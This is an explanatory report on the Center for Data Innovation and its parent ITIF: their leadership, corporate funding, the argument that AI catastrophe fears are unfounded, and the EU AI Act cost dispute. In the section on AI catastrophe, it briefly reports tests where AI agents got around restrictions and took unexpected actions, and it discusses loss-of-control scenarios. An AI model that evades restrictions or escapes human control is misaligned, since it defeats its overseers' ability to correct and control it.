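# The Center for Data Innovation: its leaders, its funding and its case against AI regulation

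## Who runs the Center for Data Innovation and who pays for it

The Center for Data Innovation is a research centre in Washington that works on public policy for data and artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that has argued since 2006 for policies it expects to speed up innovation. The Center has opposed most proposals for new AI law in Europe and the United States, and it has called fears of an AI catastrophe unfounded. Large technology companies help fund ITIF, and critics in Europe have cited this funding to question the Center's research.

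### A centre inside a think tank

ITIF is a policy think tank that researches public questions and tries to persuade lawmakers and officials to act on the results. Its analysts publish reports and opinion articles, send comments to government agencies, testify before Congress and run seminars for congressional staff. They also take sides on individual bills. In *Coalition Urges Congress to Reject AICOA* (2026), ITIF announced a letter from more than 30 organisations and individuals opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to restrict how a few large digital platforms run their products. ITIF led the letter with a trade body, the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT).

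ITIF describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan research and educational institute. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American tax category for charities, so donors can deduct their gifts and ITIF may not campaign for candidates. Two former members of the House of Representatives co-chair its board, the Republican Philip English and the Democrat Ron Kind, whose appointment ITIF presented as an asset in dealing with lawmakers.

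The Center is seven years younger than its parent, ITIF, which announced it on 15 July 2013 with Daniel Castro as director (ITIF, 2013). Castro said that governments at every level needed "data literate" policymakers, and that the Center would explain data to people in government and government to people in the data industries. Its early projects were a study of how data was changing American communities, an annual Data Innovation Day and a free weekly newsletter. The announcement did not mention AI. The Center's work on AI grew out of an older argument that governments should let people collect, share and use more data.

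In practice, the Center for Data Innovation is a department of ITIF with its own name and web address. The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* describes it as part of ITIF, with staff in Washington, London and Brussels, and ITIF presents the Center's staff and publications on its own website. When ITIF opened a European programme in Brussels in November 2015, however, ITIF (2015) called the Center "an affiliated research institute", which might suggest a separate organisation.

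### From Atkinson to Castro

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for twenty years. Before that he was vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, where he directed a project on technology and the "new economy", according to the US Economic Development Administration's profile *Robert Atkinson*. Under Atkinson, ITIF made defending large American technology companies an explicit aim. *Big Tech Policy*, the home page of ITIF's Aegis Project, commits the organisation to identifying and opposing laws, in the US and abroad, that weaken those companies' competitive position, citing economic competition with China. The Aegis Project is not part of the Center's own programme, but the Center is part of ITIF, which runs the project.

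Castro worked in computer security before moving into policy. He studied foreign service at Georgetown University and information security at Carnegie Mellon, then built training simulations at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. He later audited the IT security of federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office, which checks government spending and performance for Congress. He joined ITIF in 2007 and rose to vice president. In 2015 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker appointed him to an advisory council on the department's data, and ITIF credits him with a key role in advancing the OPEN Government Data Act.

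On 16 September 2025 ITIF announced that Atkinson would retire as president at the end of April 2026 and that the board had unanimously chosen Castro to replace him. Castro took office on 4 May 2026, and ITIF presented the change as a handover to a long-serving insider. Atkinson has stayed on as a senior fellow, according to ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*.

Castro seems to have remained director of the Center after he took over ITIF, although ITIF has given two accounts. Its May 2026 press release said he had "previously served as vice president and director" of the Center, while his ITIF staff biography, *Daniel Castro*, which was current in November 2026, said he "founded and is director of" it. The biography is better evidence because ITIF rewrote it after the succession, putting the vice presidency in the past but leaving the directorship in the present tense. The press release could also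 mean that only the vice presidency had ended. In late November 2026, ITIF's page for the *Center for Data Innovation* listed only Castro, the associate director Michelle Lopes Maldonado and a research assistant, David Kertai.

Castro almost certainly still directs the Center, so one person is now responsible for both its conclusions on AI and the income of the organisation that pays for them. He also writes much of what the Center publishes, including at least three of the seven most recent items on its page in November.

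### The AI policy staff in Washington

Until the spring of 2026, Hodan Omaar led much of the Center's work on AI as senior policy manager. She had been a technology and risk consultant in London and a crypto-economist in Berlin, and had a degree in economics and mathematics from Edinburgh. Her subjects at the Center included state AI safety laws, South Korea's AI act and the electricity demand of data centres. ITIF's *Hodan Omaar* page now lists her as a former employee and dates her last publication 26 April 2026.

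Maldonado joined in June 2026 as associate director of AI policy. ITIF said she had served three terms in the Virginia House of Delegates, founded its technology caucus and helped lead a national task force of state legislators on AI. She had earlier practised technology law at two large firms and worked as senior counsel at AOL.

ITIF's introduction left out the best-known part of Maldonado's record. She was the chief patron, or lead sponsor, of House Bill 2094, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094*. The bill covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or shape consequential decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, health care and insurance. In *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future of State-Level Regulation* (2025), Levi and Ridgway explained that companies would have had to safeguard against algorithmic discrimination,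 in which AI systems unlawfully disfavour people because of who they are. The state's attorney general could have sought civil penalties from companies that failed to comply. The legislature passed the bill in February 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, and the House let the veto stand on 2 April.

So the Center gave its main AI policy post in Washington to someone who had tried to enact a broad state law on high-risk AI, the kind of statute that ITIF's staff have usually argued against. This suggests that ITIF doesn't hire only people who have consistently favored deregulation, but it is weaker evidence that its staff publish a range of views. ITIF's *Michelle Lopes Maldonado* lists eight publications since June 2026, and several call for legislation. She wants Congress to write clear rules for when the government may shut down access to a frontier model (one of the most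 capable general-purpose AI models), and she supports a bill against the theft of AI models if lawmakers narrow it first. But none of the eight discusses the general duties on developers and deployers that were the core of HB 2094, and on copyright she asks for "targeted enforcement" instead of sweeping restrictions, which is the Center's usual position. Six months of articles are not enough to show whether she changed her mind or the post leads her to write about other subjects.

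### Where the money comes from

ITIF is funded mainly by donations. Its annual tax return, the Form 990, is public, and the website Siviq republishes the data. In the year to the end of February 2025, ITIF took in $5.80 million, of which $5.25 million, or 90 per cent, was contributions and grants, according to Siviq's *Information Technology and Innovation*. Most of the rest was investment income. ITIF spent $6.93 million, leaving a deficit of $1.12 million. The year before, contributions were $6.35 million and the deficit was only about $113,000, according to the earlier return in Siviq's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*.

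| Year to the end of February | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $8.25 million | $5.26 million | +$2.99 million |
| 2023 | $7.57 million | $7.49 million | +$0.08 million |
| 2024 | $6.65 million | $6.76 million | −$0.11 million |
| 2025 | $5.80 million | $6.93 million | −$1.12 million |

ITIF's revenue more than doubled between 2014 and 2022, then fell by 30 per cent in three years. ITIF is in no immediate danger, with net assets of $8.6 million at the end of February 2025, but Castro inherited an organisation that was spending more than it raised. Staff costs made up about 69 per cent of spending. Atkinson's total pay was $648,759 and Castro's, as vice president, was $341,577.

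ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Its 61 entries are 55 companies and trade associations, five foundations and one "Anonymous". They include several of the companies that build the most capable AI models (Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft) and firms that design or make chips, such as Nvidia, Intel and TSMC. OpenAI is not listed. AI companies are one group of ITIF's business funders, which also include drug makers, railways, telephone and cable companies, Walmart and Disney.

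ITIF does not publish what each donor gave. If each of the 61 listed donors had given just over $10,000, the total would be little more than $610,000, about 12 per cent of the contributions in the latest return. This suggests that many gave far more, though the comparison is rough because the list and the return may cover different years. Outsiders cannot tell whether the budget depends on five donors or fifty. American charities must report their large donors to the tax authority but may keep the names out of the public copy of the return. Donors occasionally disclose their own gifts. In *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, the Hewlett Foundation reports a grant of $100,000 over two years from November 2020, partly to help ITIF hire a cybersecurity fellow.

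ITIF reports no separate budget for the Center and does not say which donors, if any, give money specifically for its work. The closest figure in the return is the $183,735 that ITIF spent on three employees in Europe in the year to February 2025, but ITIF does not say whether all three worked for the Center.

### Industry ties and the dispute over them

Critics of the Center tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that ITIF's funders benefit from its positions, that readers learn too little about those funders, and that money has changed the analysts' conclusions.

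Several of the funders have an interest in the proposed AI laws because they build or sell the systems those laws would regulate. ITIF says through the Aegis Project that it aims to protect large American technology companies from harmful laws. In July 2021, after the Center estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years, The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with 'warnings' from US think tank* (2021) drew attention to ITIF directors who worked in government affairs or public policy for Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Oracle, Qualcomm and TSMC. ITIF's return for the year to February 2025 still lists the directors from Amazon, Qualcomm and TSMC, but not the other four. ITIF doesn't give directors' employers on the form, so it is unclear from the form whether the other four companies sent replacements.

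The board chooses ITIF's president, and its independent members review the president's pay. ITIF counts 23 of its 24 voting directors as independent. On a Form 990, "independent" roughly means that a director takes no pay from the charity and has no significant business dealings with it, so a lobbyist for a donor company can qualify.

ACT, ITIF's partner in the June 2026 letter, calls itself a voice of small technology firms. But *Innovation or irrelevance*, a study of technology lobbying by SOMO, a Dutch research group on multinational companies, reports that most of ACT's money comes from Apple. ACT told SOMO that its sponsors have no say in its positions.

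The evidence on disclosure is mixed. The most specific complaint concerns the EU Transparency Register, a public database in which organisations that seek to influence the EU institutions declare their interests. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), the work of two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, compared entries in the register. Google had declared that it was a member of the Center, but the Center's own entry named no members or funders. The Center's position paper on the EU's Digital Services Act also mentioned no ties to technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory saw a clear breach of the register's code and filed complaints against both the Center and ITIF. The code obliges lobbyists to name, where applicable, the clients or members they represent, so whether there was a breach depends on whether a company that supports a think tank counts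 as a member in that sense, as Google evidently thought it did.

ITIF discloses more about its supporters on its own website than on the Center's. It publishes a list of donors, though the law doesn't require it to. It also marked a Center event in January 2026 as sponsored by Google. Charity Navigator's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, a rating for fiscal year 2025, gives ITIF full marks for its financial statements and audit committee, but none for making its tax return available on its website. On the Center's website, *About the Center* refers only to "a diverse range of corporations, charitable foundations, and individual contributors". A legislator who reads a Center report there has to know that the Center belongs to ITIF, and then go to ITIF's website, to learn that Meta and Microsoft are among the supporters.

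The critics have produced no direct evidence that money changed a conclusion, such as a draft that ITIF altered at a donor's request, a contract with conditions, or a position that it reversed after a gift. The Next Web pointed to the list of directors, advised readers to distrust the €31 billion estimate, and called the arithmetic "fuzzy" without working through it. Corporate Europe Observatory went further and wrote that technology firms and their lobby groups "seem to have been involved" in setting up, funding and overseeing the two organisations. Even if they were, that would not show that they altered a finding.

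ITIF told SOMO that the charge was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" that attacked the messenger and avoided the substance of the research. It said its analysts would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money. The World Economic Forum's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* notes that ITIF has a written code of ethics that includes independence from external direction. The code proves little about ITIF's conduct, but ITIF is right that the source of a study's funding does not settle whether the study is correct.

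SOMO's answer to ITIF is more careful than the usual accusation and harder to rebut. SOMO accepts that each think tank may sincerely believe its own analysis, but argues that companies give to organisations that already agree with them, so those organisations' views reach lawmakers more often, with more staff and events behind them. Money would then have an effect even if no analyst ever changed a sentence, so ITIF's assurance that it would have thought the same anyway does not answer this argument. The donor list and the tax returns are consistent with SOMO's argument, but they would look much the same if donors had no strategy beyond general goodwill towards a friendly think tank.

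One way to test the stronger charge is to look for positions that go against the funders' interests. ITIF told SOMO that it has criticised major technology companies and backed reforms they did not want, but SOMO quoted no examples. On copyright, ITIF's donors have competing interests. Disney, Universal Music and the Motion Picture Association depend on copyright, while Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic train AI models on large amounts of text, images and sound. The Center's position is closer to the developers'. Maldonado told the European Commission in June 2026 that copyright rules should not restrict beneficial uses of AI to prevent harms that existing law already covers. Some donors would prefer a different position, but this one suits the AI companies, so it is little evidence of whether the Center would oppose them.

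California's AI safety law of 2025 is a better test of funders' influence. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. In October Omaar argued that the law got "more wrong than right", mainly because she wanted a national framework rather than a single state's law. The Center was publicly disagreeing with an AI developer on ITIF's list of supporters. Other positions are what a sceptic would expect. In November 2026 Castro opposed sweeping new limits on AI chip exports that would reduce Nvidia's sales. ITIF does not disclose the size of each gift, so nobody outside it can say whether Anthropic is one of the funders it depends on most.

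## The argument that fears of AI catastrophe are unfounded

ITIF took a public position on AI catastrophe in December 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared, through an online vote for its annual Luddite Award. The award, named after the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century, was a mock prize for the year's worst attack on innovation. The ten nominees (ITIF, 2015) included the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food. On 19 January 2016, ITIF announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had come first with 27 per cent of the vote.

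Atkinson named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the winners but said neither was personally a Luddite. He complained that doomsday talk frightens policymakers and the public into supporting less research, and argued that a country that wants higher wages should instead speed up AI. In remarks that Gizmodo Australia quoted, he wrote that it was debatable whether AI would ever become fully autonomous, and that such a future was "more like a century than a decade" away.

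Gizmodo Australia objected that ITIF had misdescribed its targets. The open letter behind the nomination came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Its signatories warned that AI could escape human control, but they wanted oversight and safety research and did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Atkinson partly conceded the point when he said that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research on safety. The objection is weaker for another of the ten nominees, the campaigners against "killer robots", who did want a ban. Atkinson's fear that such warnings might cause research funding to dry up proved unfounded, as spending on AI has grown enormously since.

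Atkinson kept to this position. In June 2016 he published a report on AI myths, and ITIF warned in *New Report Rebuts Hyperbolic Myths About Hypothetical Harms from Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that such myths could lead policymakers to hold the technology back. Atkinson (2023) told a Senate forum on AI and jobs that change would probably be gradual and, with better help for displaced workers, manageable. *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (2024), which he wrote with David Moschella, a non-resident senior fellow at ITIF, disputes 40 popular beliefs about technology and the economy, including some about AI.

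### Two rules for new technology

In 2019 Castro and Michael McLaughlin, then a research assistant at ITIF, turned this attitude into a rule in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The report contrasted two approaches, which ITIF defined when it released the report. Under the precautionary principle, people who propose a technology that might cause harm must prove that it will not, and governments should limit its use until this is proven. The innovation principle holds that because most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, governments should clear the way for them and build guardrails "where necessary".

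Castro and McLaughlin called a policy precautionary if it treated AI as too dangerous to allow, too dangerous unless proven safe, or too dangerous without strict regulation. The last category covers almost any demanding law, including one that bans nothing. They blamed such policies for ten problems, including slower development, higher prices and weaker competitiveness against China. They recommended instead pilot programmes, rules for each sector, and the same performance standards for AI as for people.

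The innovation principle depends on a claim about averages, which is weak evidence about exceptional cases even if it is true. The principle works best where people can repair the damage and learn from it, as with a loan-scoring program that turns out to be biased. Nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. But nobody can prove a general-purpose technology harmless in advance either, so a strict precautionary principle would forbid nearly everything. Most of the disagreement is about how much evidence of danger should shift the burden of proof, which ITIF's definitions don't specify.

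### The theory of tech panics

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) explained why people keep raising alarms about technology by describing a four-stage "Tech Panic Cycle". During "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology and fears are low. In "Rising Panic", advocates, threatened industries, journalists and politicians amplify one another's fears until they reach "the height of hysteria". "Deflating Fears" begins as the public comes to use the product, and in "Moving On", critics start worrying about something newer.

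Grady and Castro's historical cases were printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. American newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. In May 2023 they argued that generative AI, which produces text, images and music from a user's prompts, was entering the most volatile stage of the cycle. They asked policymakers to pause any new rule aimed directly at generative AI.

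Castro had first applied the scheme to privacy. Its earliest statement seems to be ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), which he wrote with Alan McQuinn. It argued that privacy advocates' "outsized claims" reach policymakers through the news media "before cooler heads prevail". Castro's slides for the launch, *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015), already used the present names for the stages. The Center reused that title in March 2023 for ITIF's *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023), which called for faster AI development instead of a pause. The underlying idea is older. Adam Thierer, a fellow sceptic of technology regulation, reviewed the privacy report in the Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015) and placed it in a line of work on "moral panics" and "technopanics" to which he had contributed.

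Thierer liked the report but noted that Castro and McQuinn never said what harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. The omission matters more for AI because Castro used the theory to advise policymakers. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023) urged them to hold off on new rules until the last stage of the cycle, when the fear has passed. But a well-founded fear may not pass, and a legislator in the middle of the cycle cannot use the theory to tell whether the fear is well founded.

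A history of exaggerated fears is still a reason for some initial doubt, but how much depends on which cases are included. Grady and Castro picked creative media, where people feared for morals, jobs and taste, and the public ended up delighted with the product. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a 2016 attack on ITIF's prize, cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use. In that case, the alarm was correct and the restrictions worked. No list of past alarms could include a correct warning of human extinction, since nobody would be left to write the list, so every doomsday prediction on it would have failed whether the risk had been large or small.

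Grady and Castro also wrote that many alarmists have an incentive to exaggerate because alarm attracts funding. ITIF rejects this kind of reasoning when critics apply it to ITIF's own donors. By that standard, fundraising by advocacy groups does not refute a warning about AI.

### Does the lack of evidence show safety?

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the post, which Geudens (2026) reproduced in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The two men fit the tech-panic theory badly, because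 Coxon had given up his job and Hubinger was warning about his own employer's product.

Castro answered them on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He argued that Hubinger's number has no empirical basis. No AI system has ever become an autonomous, self-improving agent with its own goal of eliminating humans, he wrote, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. He added that there is no model for converting the abilities of today's systems into a probability of extinction.

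He is right that 10 per cent is a personal judgement and not a measurement, but the same lack of evidence leaves no basis for a low number. Missing evidence counts in favour of safety only to the extent that danger would have produced evidence by now. Nobody has yet built and released superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so the world would look much as it does today whether such a system would be lethal or harmless. Because the lack of evidence is about equally likely in either case, it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

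Early warning signs are more informative, and researchers can look for them in existing models. Castro accepts that they have found some in controlled tests, where AI agents have got around restrictions and taken actions their developers did not expect. Tests that found no warning signs would be reassuring if they were good enough, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself.

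Castro's better argument is that extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire objectives that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources. Humans must then fail to detect or contain it, and it must overcome the remaining technical, institutional and physical obstacles. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If each step has a 50 per cent probability, the total is about 3 per cent. At 20 per cent per step it is about 0.03 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 33 per cent. A figure of only about 63 per cent at each step is enough to produce Hubinger's 10 per cent.

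So a chain of five steps can support either side, and choosing between them requires estimates that Castro says nobody can make. The steps also make one another more likely. A vastly more capable system would probably be better at acquiring resources and at hiding what it was doing. Castro replies that greater capability could also make a system better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints. That would help if the system already had the right aims, but alignment research has yet to solve the problem of giving it those aims.

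His two precedents are weaker than they look. One is "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the world. No one has built such machines, so this fear has not been tested. The other is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had strong evidence against this before they switched it on, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years. There is no comparable evidence from nature that superintelligence would be safe.

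Castro notes that self-driving cars and household robots are still limited, but adds that this does not make superintelligence "impossible or distant". Newport gave an easier answer to the same warnings in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. Castro's view is more defensible, but it lacks the reassurance that Atkinson offered in 2015.

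### Present benefits and future ones

Castro's second premise is that AI's benefits "are already tangible" while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative", as he said in a statement from ITIF (2026) against the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (December 2025), he had pointed to breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research.

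But these benefits come from systems that already exist, and a ban on superintelligence alone would not take them away. It would prevent the further benefits of later systems, but those are predictions, as the harms are. Castro himself says only that more capable AI "could" accelerate medical breakthroughs. Rapid progress so far is a good reason to expect more benefits, and also to take seriously the warnings about what more capable systems might do. Yet Castro asks for much firmer evidence of future harms than of future benefits.

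Castro's reply does not depend on today's products. He argues that more capable models could help researchers find security flaws, test safeguards and study how AI systems work inside, so holding AI back would also hold back the tools for making it safe. This is a serious point, but it supports moving fast only if the tools arrive before the dangers. He claims only that the evidence "does not establish that capability growth inevitably makes AI harder to control". Few people who want to slow down rest their case on inevitability, since a one-in-ten chance of AI becoming harder to control would be enough for them.

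Delay would also do permanent harm if people died waiting for a cure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also rejects policy based on speculative fears, but CNAS (2025) warned that an AI disaster could itself derail progress.

### What slowing down would cost, and China

ITIF's third premise is that a slowdown would hurt the United States without making anyone safer. Castro argued in the September statement that China will not stop because America does, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. A day after his answer to Coxon and Hubinger, he made a related case in the *National Review* article *Don't Sacrifice American Capitalism to AI Anxiety*. According to the summary in ITIF's list of his publications, the article argues that the country should deal with specific AI risks without giving up the economic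 freedom and competition that give it an edge over China.

This is a strong argument against a ban in one country alone, but a much weaker one against safety requirements. Wilson (2024) argued in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that safety testing costs so little compared with training a model that it could not slow American companies much. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, went further and argued that the national security problem calls for stronger regulation. Abiri criticized the belief that a country becomes safer by removing every safeguard that might slow it in the race. That belief depends on the assumption that the winner can control what it has built, which Coxon and Hubinger doubt.

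Not every proposed slowdown would leave other countries free to race ahead. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Castro could fairly answer that nobody has shown China would take part. But the claim that China "will not stop" when America stops alone does not settle whether governments can reach and enforce an agreement.

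In October 2026 Castro accepted one form of cooperation, arguing that antitrust law should let competing AI companies develop common safety standards. But in his September essay he had rejected slowing frontier development, even though he reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for it. Anthropic and Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, both help to fund ITIF, but so does Nvidia, which would have more to lose from a slowdown.

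### One remedy for each harm

ITIF's alternative is to split "AI risk" into separate problems and give each its own remedy. Moschella did this most fully in ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), which answered twelve common fears one by one. He argued that better data would correct bias, legislation could protect privacy, and AI would help to detect deepfakes. He thought governments should start with existing law and regulate further only where experience showed a need. In December 2025, Castro proposed monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems.

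The method suits harms that are familiar and recur often enough for a regulator to learn from them. It does not address the twelfth fear Moschella discussed, that AI systems would "go rogue" and take control. He called that idea "the stuff of science fiction" and proposed no safeguard. Waiting for experience also assumes that governments can respond quickly once they have it. LawAI, a legal research institute, instead assumes that building the institutions to govern transformative AI will take years and so cannot wait until the technology exists.

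Omaar came closer than anyone else at ITIF to meeting this objection. In her December 2023 *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she proposed an institute to watch for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It would be modeled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The institute would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to notify and what to do if someone built it. The proposal had limits, since companies would join voluntarily and the institute would detect AGI but not do the technical work of making it safe. But it was a targeted safeguard against a danger that had not yet appeared, and Moschella's approach did not allow for such safeguards.

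Castro used to doubt the danger of cyberattacks, but he now accepts it and disputes how to respond. In May 2026 he said that the "cyber threat is real", but he called AI-powered defence by American companies "the only solution" and opposed new controls on the models, as ITIF (2026) reported.

### From science fiction to real risks

In a June 2023 essay, Moschella replied to a one-sentence statement in which Hinton, Altman and other leading figures in AI ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thought climate change was a better comparison because AI, like fossil fuels, is useful, widespread and likely to do its damage gradually. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, since gradual damage is easiest to limit early. He also wrote that machines that surpass humans in general intelligence were a very long time away, "if ever".

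Six months later Omaar was more cautious. She too used the Large Hadron Collider to mock talk of "God-like AI". But she conceded to senators that experts disagreed about AGI, that policymakers could not know which group was right, and that they would therefore have to contend with the potential risks.

By December 2025 Castro was arguing mainly against prohibition. He wrote that today's systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" and that a ban on superintelligence would break with an American tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* quoted his op-ed's description of AI as "knowledge applied through computation". That description blurs the difference between understanding a machine and building one, though a government could ban only the building.

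In September 2026 Castro conceded more, writing that AI poses "real risks that can be measured and studied", including fraud, cyberattacks and agents that evade restrictions, and that these call for serious investment in testing, monitoring and security. He accepted that researchers had demonstrated parts of the extinction scenario in controlled settings, and that potentially catastrophic risks justify research "precisely because uncertainty remains". Some of the difference from 2023 may come from the change of author, since Moschella and Castro may never have agreed. But the recommendation not to slow down has stayed the same since Atkinson's award.

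Two weeks before that essay, the Institute for Security and Technology published *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey that found much more worry among national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Their median best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Sixty-one per cent put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

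The Future of Life Institute, whose open letter prompted the Luddite nomination in 2015, supported the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to conduct it. The sponsor's interest is a reason to check the wording and the choice of respondents, but it does not make the answers wrong. Castro's objection to Hubinger also applies here, because a survey collects judgements and cannot measure the risk. The catastrophe described in the question is also far less severe than extinction and could result from deliberate misuse, a danger that Castro acknowledges.

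The survey is harder to reconcile with Castro's views on China and cybersecurity. Most of the national security professionals surveyed thought the danger was already as great as the race with China could justify, though they might be expected to worry most about losing it. Among the 42 who answered the questions on cybersecurity, 88 per cent expected significant or transformational gains for defence, much as Castro does. But 57 per cent thought the balance would shift towards attackers in the near term, and 93 per cent wanted mandatory regulation. They gave these answers before the AI security incidents of July 2026.

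## The campaign against the EU AI Act

The Center opened its Brussels programme in November 2015 with Paul MacDonnell as head of European policy. At the launch, Atkinson said Europe had "an outsized influence on data policy" and needed an impartial source of research, according to ITIF. Eline Chivot later took charge of the office as a senior policy analyst. In the announcement, Chivot and Castro's *Center for Data Innovation Welcomes Eline Chivot to Lead Brussels Office*, Castro complained that European policymakers were starting to "flirt with" policies that would affect data-driven innovation.

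Benjamin Mueller, another senior policy analyst, wrote the Center's main work on the AI Act in 2021. He had a doctorate in international relations and had been chief of staff at a financial technology company in London. ITIF now lists him as a former employee. Patrick Grady, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on tech panics with Castro, was still writing about Europe for the Center in September 2026. It is unclear who, if anyone, works in the Brussels office today. The Center claims on its website to have staff there, but none of the three people ITIF listed as Center staff in November 2026 had a European post.

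### What the Act requires

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page. It bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those that score people on their social behaviour or recognise emotions at work. Most other systems pose limited or minimal risk and face light rules or almost none.

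The Act's main burden falls on high-risk systems, which can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in transport or robotic surgery. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, listed the draft Act's requirements for these systems. The developer had to manage risks throughout the system's life, test it, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and have the system log its operation. Users had to be able to interpret the output, and a human had to be able to override the system or switch it off. The developer also needed a quality management system, a set of documented internal procedures, and had to pass a conformity assessment, which checked that the product met all these requirements.

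### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021 Mueller published ITIF's study of the draft, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which presented the proposal as the most restrictive AI regulation in the world. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent and that a small firm would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40 per cent of its profit.

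The raw numbers came from a study that the Commission had ordered from CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, took as their unit an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated what it would cost each year to meet five requirements:

| Requirement | Cost per system |
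|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17 per cent of the development cost. Renda and colleagues then applied this percentage to two forecasts of AI investment. In the higher forecast, EU investment grows from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025. If the full 17 per cent applied to every AI system in that forecast, companies would pay €31.3 billion over the five years, including €11.4 billion in 2025. Mueller's totals are so close to these that he almost certainly made the same calculation. The lower forecast would have given him €13.6 billion.

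CEPS replied in September 2021, after headlines that the law could cost Europe $36 billion. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) accused the Center of recompiling CEPS's numbers in a misleading way and made two corrections. First, the 17 per cent applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 per cent of the total and the Commission expected to be between 5 and 15 per cent. Second, a company pays the full 17 per cent only if it meets none of the requirements already, and most developers would check that their product is accurate even if the law didn't require it.

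If only a tenth of systems count as high-risk, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion. Renda and colleagues also deducted 9 per cent of the cost at first, and 36 per cent by 2025, for existing good practice, which brings the five-year total down to €2.4 billion. So nearly all of the difference between €31 billion and €2.4 billion comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk.

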